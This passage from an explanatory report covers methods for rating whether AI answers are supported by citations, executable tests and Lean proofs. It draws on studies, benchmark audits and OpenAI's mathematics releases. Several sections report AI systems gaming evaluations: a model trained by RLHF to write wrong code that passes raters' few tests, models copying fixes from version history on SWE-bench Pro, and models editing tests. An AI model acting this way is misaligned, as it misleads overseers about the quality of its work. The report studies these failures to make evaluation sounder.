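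4. Put "According to this source" in front of the claim and decide whether the resulting sentence is accurate.
5. Record whether the evidence supports the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicts it.
6. Rate the answer as a whole only after judging every claim.

The list combines instructions from several studies, which differ on what counts as sufficient evidence.

GopherCite's raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence "must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". If a rater needed any extra information to be convinced, the answer counted as unsupported. Raters couldn't use a search engine, and the interface hid the page's web address, so they had only the quotation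 and the page's title to judge by.

One question was which town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, has a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence that describes Castleford as home to a rugby league team, the Castleford Tigers. Raters found the answer plausible but unsupported, presumably because the quotation includes neither the county nor the river. Someone who knows Yorkshire could fill in the rest from memory, but the rule about extra information forbids this.

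An answer can also be supported but not plausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and it quoted a page that makes this claim. The quotation supports the answer, but the answer repeats the question without explaining why the seeds are there.

GopherCite's instructions require raters who know that an answer is false to mark it as unsupported, even if the quotation supports it. The rating therefore depends partly on what the rater knows, and readers can't tell whether an "unsupported" rating reflects inadequate evidence or a false claim.

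*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement $s$ meets it for a source $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", even if $P$ is wrong. Raters should say yes only if every part of the statement follows from the source, so a statement fails if it has misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail.

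The standard applies to what a sentence means in context. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The rater judges the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this claim, although it never states his age. The standard therefore allows arithmetic if the source supplies the numbers.

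Rashkin and colleagues had raters read each answer without the source and say whether they understood it. Raters saw the source only if they said yes. A rater who has already read the source can use it to make sense of a vague answer without noticing, and Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding it at first was crucial for keeping raters strict.

For most protocols, "according to this source" is the better test because it separates whether the source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. Raters who believe a well-supported claim is false can still report that in a separate box.

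### Changing only the evidence

Menick and colleagues tested whether raters follow such instructions. They took 115 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers from an existing dataset, and varied the evidence that raters saw next to each answer.

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
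| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

The answers were the same each time, so the difference of 80 percentage points comes from the evidence. All four kinds of evidence were real Wikipedia text, so they would have passed an existence check. These raters evidently didn't reward a correct answer just because it came with a real quotation.

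The increase from 51.3% to 83.5% is harder to interpret because the passages people chose were usually whole paragraphs and the others were single sentences, so some of the gain may come from length. Even with the passages people chose, about one reference answer in six failed. The best version of GopherCite scored 80.0% on the same questions, which is within the margin of error of the human-made reference.

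Rashkin and colleagues varied the answers instead. They trained some models to answer from a document and others to answer without it, then had raters compare the answers with the document. Of the answers they could understand, raters judged that the document supported 87% to 88% of those from models that had the document and 22% to 25% of those from models that did not. Raters could therefore distinguish answers based on the document from answers that only sounded right.

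### Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

Both studies used carefully chosen raters, so their results don't show what an untrained crowd would do. Menick and colleagues recruited people in the UK who had a degree and spoke English as their first language. To join the pool, a rater had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on which answers were plausible, which were supported and which of each pair was better. Over four rounds of recruitment, 113 people passed. Three of them rated each answer, and the majority decided.

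Selecting raters this way makes them consistent, but it also passes on the researchers' blind spots. For example, Menick and colleagues trained and checked raters with data that didn't cover quotations from satire or fiction, so they didn't notice in their quality checks that raters would accept such quotations as support.

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters and had five of them judge each answer. Depending on the task, any two raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether the source supported the answer. A measure that corrects for chance agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

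The raters agreed less with two of the paper's authors, who acted as experts on 50 examples from each of two tasks. Agreement was 86% on one task and 78% on the other, and the raters were more lenient. One answer said the singer John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the sentence it relied on named the founder only as "Mayer". The raters accepted it and the experts didn't, apparently because the shorter name left some doubt about who was meant. Showing the page's title would settle many such cases.

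Judging whether evidence supports a claim is slow. By the end of the study, raters took an average of 73 seconds to judge a short conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a summary of a news article. Most answers that developers now want rated are much longer than either.

### Citation precision and recall

To score a whole answer, a protocol has to combine the judgements about its parts. Most do this with versions of two measures from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations:

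$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fully supported statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Take this invented answer about an invented bridge, which has four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Citation | What the source contains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harle Bridge opened in 1931. | A | The opening year | Full |
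| | B | Walks near the bridge | None |
| It is 240 metres long and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | C | The length | Partial |
| | D | The traffic figure | Partial |
| It closed in 2019 because inspectors found rust. | E | The closure in 2019, but no reason | Partial |
| The repairs took two years. | None | | |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. For precision, A counts and B doesn't. Liu and colleagues count a partially supporting citation if the sources together support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. C and D therefore count, but E doesn't, because the reason for the closure is still missing. Precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

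A protocol needs both measures because either one is easy to raise in ways that lower the other. If the answer kept only citation A, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would fall to 25%. If it attached all five sources to every sentence, recall would stay at 50%, but precision would fall to 15% because only 3 of the 20 citations would count.

The result also depends on how the rater divides the answer. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement, for simplicity. The bridge answer has four sentences but six claims, and its sources support four of the claims: the opening year, the length, the traffic and the closure in 2019. Counting claims instead of sentences raises the answer's recall from 50% to 67%. Splitting an answer into claims is fairer, but two raters may split it differently, so a protocol should set the list of claims before anyone rates them.

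A citation requirement also has to specify which statements it covers. Liu and colleagues required citations for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They excluded statements a system makes about itself and questions it asks the user.

### What the measurements show

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to four search engines that wrote answers with citations in early 2023, using 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Recall, the first of these figures, was much lower for YouChat (11.1%) than for the other three (58.7% to 68.7%).

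Bing Chat had the highest precision but the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest ratings. Four systems are too few to show a general rule, but Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. The more precise systems tended to copy from the pages they cited, whether or not the text answered the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. These statements were supported by their citations but didn't help the user. A rating protocol that scores only support would encourage such copying, so GopherCite's question about plausibility is worth keeping.

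More recent figures for precision are higher. Rao and colleagues report that in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which they call DRBench, the share of citations that supported their claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with web search. These tasks and systems are very different from those of 2023, so the two sets of figures can't show how much any one product has improved.

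*DeepResearch Bench* also counts "effective citations", the average number of supporting citations per task. Google's research agent came first with 111, although its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's agent. Such a count rewards long reports with many references. Neither measure covers claims without citations, so an agent could score 100% for accuracy by citing only its safest claims. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both measures.

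Studies that count claims, or score citations by stricter criteria, tend to give worse results. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, most of Claude Opus 5's claims lacked full support. DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, uses rubrics to score answers to 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. Rao and colleagues report that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, and that these were the weakest areas overall. The rubrics for medicine and law carried the heaviest penalties.

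Some failures happen when one part of a system summarises the work of another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research agents in which an orchestrator, the model that writes the final report, works from notes by several researcher models. In one example, a researcher cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another, a researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The cited source didn't contain that percentage, which came from other documents the researcher had read but not cited.

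A rater who sees only the final report can't tell a figure that lost its citation during editing from an invented one, and should mark both as unsupported. The developer needs to know which one occurred, because to prevent lost citations, the system must keep each claim and its source together as it edits.

### Automated support checks

Human raters are too slow to check every claim in a long report, so developers increasingly use models. Usually, a model receives the source text and the claim and decides whether the text entails the claim. AutoAIS, for example, automates the standard of Rashkin and colleagues in this way. AttrScore also distinguishes claims that the source contradicts from claims that go beyond what it says.

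*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) cites earlier findings that AutoAIS scores correlate highly with human judgements, but it uses human labels for its own evaluation. This is reasonable, because a checker can correlate well with people and still be wrong about many individual claims. For example, a checker might accept 95% of the claims that the evidence supports and 30% of those it doesn't (invented figures). A system that supports 50% of its claims would then score 62.5%, and one that supports 80% would score 82%. The checker ranks the two systems correctly, but it overstates both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 19.5.

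If people label a sample of the same claims, a developer can correct for this. Let $m$ be the share of claims that the checker accepts, $a$ the share of supported claims it accepts and $b$ the share of unsupported claims it accepts. The true share of supported claims is then

$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

For the first system, this gives (0.625 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.50. The correction adjusts the average but can't identify which claims the checker got wrong. The sample also has to come from the system under test, because a checker may be more lenient towards one system's style than another's.

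One likely error is mistaking similar wording for support. In GopherCite's test, the sentence that shared the most wording with the question and answer satisfied raters only about half the time, so a checker that relies on shared words will accept a lot of weak evidence. Another likely error is using outside knowledge. A large model may have learned in training that Castleford is on the River Aire and accept a quotation that doesn't mention this, and a person from Yorkshire might do the same. The instructions should forbid using outside knowledge, and a developer can test for it by pairing true claims with irrelevant passages.

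A checker also has to be able to read the source. Miroyan and colleagues labelled the citations in only about 800 of their 24,000 conversations, partly because text was hard to extract from many web pages and partly because of the cost. Without the source, a model can judge citations only by how they look. Hou and colleagues had four models rate answers without the sources, so none of them was checking whether the evidence supported the claims. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the models judged and by 1.8 points when human experts did. A similar increase in the number of citations lowered that chance by 12.8 points with one model and made no significant difference with two others.

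### What people do with citations

People usually don't open sources, even when they can. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which about 300 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Participants were randomly shown zero, one or five citations. Some saw citations found by searching the web for the text of the answer, while others saw unrelated links left over from earlier participants' questions.

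Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations did not produce significantly more trust than one.

Participants checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 58% of the participants who saw citations never checked any. Actual checking may have been even rarer, because pointing the mouse at a citation displayed its web address, which may have counted as a check. Participants who checked trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people check when they are already suspicious, though some may have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address.

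Voters in Search Arena gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, and the number of sources also mattered in itself. On the study's normalised scale, an extra unit of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, and an extra unit of length raised it to about 58%. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the irrelevant citations and found sources on loosely related topics and claims that differed slightly from the source. Such mistakes are hard to spot without opening the page.

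Researchers seem to judge citations more critically. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, found that the number of citations had much less influence than in Search Arena and that voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou and colleagues reanalysed these votes and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The two analyses use largely the same votes, so they aren't independent evidence. Most developers also can't afford to have researchers rate everything.

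### Designing the rating form

Since citations sway people who don't read them, the form should make reading the evidence part of the task. It can show one claim at a time, next to the quoted passage and the title of its source, and hide how many citations the whole answer has. If the evidence is a link, the rater can paste in the sentences that support the claim. Liu and colleagues asked their raters to do this and paid them $1.00 for each answer with citations, which took about four minutes on average to rate. A rater who finds nothing to paste should mark the claim as unsupported.

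The judgements about claims should then limit the overall rating. When only one of two answers was both plausible and supported, GopherCite's raters had to prefer it; otherwise they could choose freely. Good style could therefore decide between two supported answers, but couldn't make an unsupported answer win over a plausible, supported one. For longer answers, a developer can set a minimum for precision and recall instead. Answers should get no credit for the number of citations alone, and Menick and colleagues went further by telling raters to favour shorter evidence.

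Written reasons help expose raters' misunderstandings, but they take time. Rashkin and colleagues required them only in the pilot, when rating a conversational answer took 375 seconds on average. The average fell to 137 seconds at the start of the main study, mostly because raters no longer had to write reasons. A developer could ask raters for reasons during their training and on a small random sample of answers afterwards.

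Some items should also test the raters. Based on GopherCite's baselines, one easy test is to pair a correct answer with a random sentence from the right article. Careful raters accepted this combination only 3.5% of the time, so someone who accepts it regularly is probably judging the answer without reading the evidence.

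## Using executable tests and formal proofs as evidence

For claims about software and mathematics, a computer can do part of the support check by running a test or checking a proof. The result deserves more trust than the model's own claim, but only if the model played no part in producing it. If the model writes "All 40 tests passed", that is still only the model's claim, so a protocol should ignore it and run the tests separately.

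### Setting up the run

The protocol has to fix three things before anything runs:

1. **Who writes the tests.** Someone other than the answering model should write them, before seeing its answer. A model that writes its own tests can pick inputs on which its program happens to work, or write a test that nothing can fail. A protocol that accepts such tests should also run them on a deliberately broken copy of the program. A test that still passes shows nothing.
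2. **Whether the model can see or change them.** A model that can see the tests can write a program that handles those inputs and no others. The tests should stay hidden, and the software should restore the original test files just before the run in case the model has edited them.
3. **Where they run.** The tests need a fresh machine that the model can't reach, with no internet access and fixed software versions, because the same test can pass under one version of Python and fail under another. The result should go straight to the rater.

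Someone still has to compare the tests with the claim. If every test uses a list of numbers, passing them doesn't support the claim that the function also sorts names.

### How much a pass is worth

If a fault shows up on a share $p$ of inputs, and each of $n$ tests uses an input drawn at random, the probability that every test misses the fault is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A fault that shows on 1% of inputs therefore survives 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time.

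| Share of inputs that show the fault | 3 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if a program passes $n$ random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than $3/n$ of inputs. The chance that a passing program is faulty also depends on what share of programs were faulty before testing. If half of a model's programs fail on 1% of inputs and the other half never fail, about 27% of the programs that pass 100 random tests are faulty.

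Random inputs often miss rare faults that a person could predict. A calendar program that fails only on 29 February will pass tests on 300 random dates about 81% of the time, but a tester who thinks of leap years can find the fault with one test. A good test set combines random inputs with edge cases that a person has chosen.

The formula also assumes that the program's author can't predict the tests. Training can break that assumption even when the model never sees them.

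### Raters who write their own tests

In the programming part of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In an earlier pilot, such raters wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all with simple inputs. The researchers designed the training reward to imitate this. Problems had an average of 34 tests, and the model earned credit for any program that passed the two simplest.

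After training, the share of wrong programs that the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test that a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so the students relied more on their tests.

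The model was small by 2026 standards, and with ten raters the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant. But correctness improved when the researchers rewarded the model for passing the full test set, whereas it had barely changed under the two-test reward. If a protocol lets hurried raters supply the tests, the reward will tend to be much like the two-test one.

### Tests that reject correct answers

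Expert-written tests have the opposite fault surprisingly often. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem description and the code, and its repair counts if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

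In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's summary puts the share with tests that reject correct solutions at 59.4% or more. Its detailed account is a little broader and counts faults in the tests, the description or both:

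- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
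- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole set. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

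Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Tests distort a rating when they reject correct programs or accept wrong ones. In an invented example, 60% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones and accept 10% of the wrong ones. Then 52% of the programs pass. One in thirteen of those is wrong, and a quarter of the programs that fail are correct. A rater should therefore read a failure as "not shown to work", and check the error message before concluding that the claim is false. An error caused by a missing function called `get_annotation`, for example, is better evidence of what the test expects than of whether the repair works.

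These errors are systematic, so collecting more ratings won't average them out. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` favors whichever model guesses or remembers it, so training on such tests rewards memory of old code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the project's later release notes.

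Developers can find many of these faults before they use a test set. They can ask several programmers to solve each task from the description alone and check that the tests accept every correct solution. If the tests need a particular function name, the description should include it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

By the time of the second audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% score is suspiciously high because about 24% of the tasks were broken in ways that should usually make a correct repair fail, not counting tasks whose main fault was lenient tests. A model that did everything right using only the information in each task might be expected to score around 76%. Some of the broken tasks may have been passable after all, but models were also getting help from elsewhere.

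A model can pass a test without doing the task. It can recognise the test's inputs and return the expected outputs, change the tests or the code that counts the passes, or find and copy someone else's solution. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, measured this copying in June 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor used an AI agent to inspect models' work on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the version history.

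By Cursor's figures, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 under the restrictions. Unless the restrictions changed something else, the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

If a copied fix passes sound tests, the result is good evidence for an answer's claim that its code fixes a bug, because the code works regardless of where it came from. But a developer can't use the same result to show that the model can fix bugs by itself. A rating protocol should specify which of these claims it gives credit for.

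Sealing the machine doesn't stop a model from using what it has memorised, so OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and never publish. The RLHF study tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect misleading programs. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the study's own model, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than guessing. For now, hidden tests in a sealed environment are more useful than probes.

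### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof can cover every input. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof with nothing left implicit. When the file compiles, Lean has checked that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reviewer still needs to search separately for two loopholes: the keyword `sorry`, which marks a skipped step, and extra axioms, which let the author assume something without proving it.

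A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim. Suppose an answer claims that a program sorts any list, but the formal statement requires only that the output always be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because nothing requires the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof checker will not detect this omission.

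The answering model often writes the formal version itself. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published 249 pages of mathematics and Lean proofs containing no `sorry`. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the same model found the results and then formalised them. A model that writes both the proof and the formal statement is much like one that writes its own tests, so a specialist should read the statement before a rater credits the proof, which is far less work than checking 249 pages.

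Even a correct statement with a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

The theorem says that the polynomial $p(x)$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, which is true. GPT-6 Astra was given a proof based on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked to write that argument in Lean. At $x = 0$, the polynomial is 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who saw only that the file compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

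Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A Lean version accompanied the paper. One of the paper's intermediate results and its closest counterpart in Lean are

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

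Here $F$ is a function, and $N^{-1}F$ is the solution of an equation with $F$ as its input. The subscript on each measure of size is the number of derivatives it includes. To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the paper needs $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ and the Lean code needs $m+5$, so the Lean result is weaker. In a second example, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

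These differences arise because a model translating a proof revises its Lean code until the file compiles, and a compiled file counts as success even if it doesn't follow the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replies in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even then, the Lean code would not verify the paper's proof. A rater can credit "this theorem is true" because of the Lean proof, but should treat "the proof in this paper is correct" as unchecked.

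The same paper argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve for every input. This limits what automatic translation can guarantee across all texts, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with one formal statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some of the results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI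 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another fourteen. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. A Lean version of the argument could not have compiled with the wrong sign in it.

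The three withdrawals don't show how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

Some manuscripts in the OpenAI release have Lean proofs and others don't, though they look alike on the page. A rater can credit a theorem if it has a Lean proof and a specialist has confirmed its statement. Without a Lean proof, someone has to read the argument, and few people can. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and that only one had been verified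 in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies the week before to supply formal proofs whenever possible.

Lean also can't establish that a result is new or worth having, so an answer that makes either claim needs other evidence. A proof can't support a claim while its author keeps it private. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A rater should give the claim no credit until outsiders can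 check the proof.

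## Genuine evidence that misleads

A claim can be false even when a real quotation supports it. The source may be unreliable, the passage may not be meant literally, the surrounding text may change its meaning, or the answer may leave out better evidence against the claim. The table gives an invented example of each, using the claim that a remedy called Tolmer syrup shortens colds.

| Problem | Genuine quotation | What the rater doesn't see | Remedy |
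|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable source | "Tolmer syrup shortens colds by two days." | The manufacturer wrote the page | A rating of the source |
| Passage not literal | "One spoonful of Tolmer and her cold was gone." | The page is a short story | Surrounding text, and a question about whether the passage is literal |
| Missing context | "Patients taking the syrup recovered two days sooner." | Next sentence: "This was due to a coding error." | Surrounding text |
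| Cherry-picking | "The Westbury trial found a two-day benefit." | Five larger trials found none | A required search for contrary evidence |

A rater who sees only the claim and the quotation has good reason to accept every row.

### Supported answers that were false

TruthfulQA, a set of questions built to elicit common misconceptions, gives an idea of how large the gap between supported and true answers can be. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In one, raters saw each answer with its quotation and decided whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and decided whether it was literally true of the real world ("truthful") and whether it reduced the uncertainty that the question raised ("informative").

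| Model | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite (best of 16 answers) | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |
| Gopher with a plain prompt | not rated | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |

At least 36.9% of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions were supported and plausible but not truthful, which is more than three-fifths of the answers that passed the support check. This minimum assumes that every truthful answer was also supported. The rate on ordinary questions should be much lower, because TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong.

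GopherCite and plain Gopher gave answers that were both truthful and informative about equally often, although GopherCite scored 8.6 percentage points lower on truthfulness alone. That gap makes it look as though quoting sources made the model less truthful, but an evasive answer can be truthful without being informative. About 10% of plain Gopher's answers were of this kind and almost none of GopherCite's were, because its developers had trained it always to answer directly. Quotations therefore didn't help on these questions, but the figures don't show that they did much harm.

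Besides the Red Bull answer, "wings", raters accepted one about what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. GopherCite replied "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. But raters rejected an answer based on a joke page about palm reading, which said that a short heart line means "you are a heartless pig". Their comments suggest they knew the accepted claims weren't true, so the problem was partly in the instructions.

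The format also favours this kind of error. A true answer to the Red Bull question is that nothing unusual happens, but if no page denies that the drink makes people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote and raters will mark the answer as unsupported. The false answer comes with a quotation close enough to the claim that a rater can justify accepting it, so it scores higher.

The format works much better when someone has published a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues suggest also letting models argue from common sense, so they could support true answers that nobody has written down.

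For passages that aren't literal, the form can include a direct question about whether the passage describes the real world. Raters could already see the page titles "Red Bull" and "Fahrenheit 451", so this question would probably have helped more than extra text.

### Unreliable sources and missing context

GopherCite used whatever pages Google Search returned. Menick and colleagues argue that limiting it to a list of approved sources would not fully solve the problem of unreliable pages. Even a fairly good source such as Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list would cover every claim that users ask about.

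It makes more sense to rate a source for a particular claim. A manufacturer's website is good evidence of what a syrup contains but weak evidence that it works. The rater can ask who published the page, whether they were in a position to know, and whether they gain if readers believe them. To answer, the rater needs the publisher's name as well as the quotation and the page's title. The form should record the source rating separately from the support judgement, so that a developer can tell whether the source was unreliable or the quotation didn't support the claim.

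Several pages can repeat the same press release, in which case they count as one source, however many links the answer gives. On contentious questions, a reputable source may present one side's view, or the majority's, as if everyone agreed. A high source rating doesn't rule this out, so the answer should attribute the view to whoever holds it.

Missing context takes less work to deal with. The program that matched the quotation has already located it in the source, so it can show the whole paragraph with the quoted words highlighted. This adds only reading time. It catches the coding error in the table, but it would miss a correction forty pages later or a retraction notice on another site. For academic papers, a program can look up retractions by DOI.

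### The arithmetic of cherry-picking

Showing more of the source doesn't help if the contrary evidence is somewhere else. Suppose that researchers test a useless treatment in 10 independent trials, and that each has a 20% chance of looking favourable by luck. The probability that at least two look favourable is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

So 62% of the time, an author can support the false claim with two genuine trials. Every quotation will match its source and support the claim.

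| Trials of the useless treatment | Chance that at least two look favourable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 93% |

The more often researchers test a useless treatment, the easier it becomes to find support for it.

To see how much selection weakens the evidence, assume that an effective treatment looks favourable in 80% of trials and a useless one in 20%. If the author picks two trials before seeing any results, both will be favourable 64% of the time for an effective treatment and 4% of the time for a useless one. Two favourable quotations are then 16 times as likely if the treatment works, so a rater who started out undecided should be 94% confident that it does.

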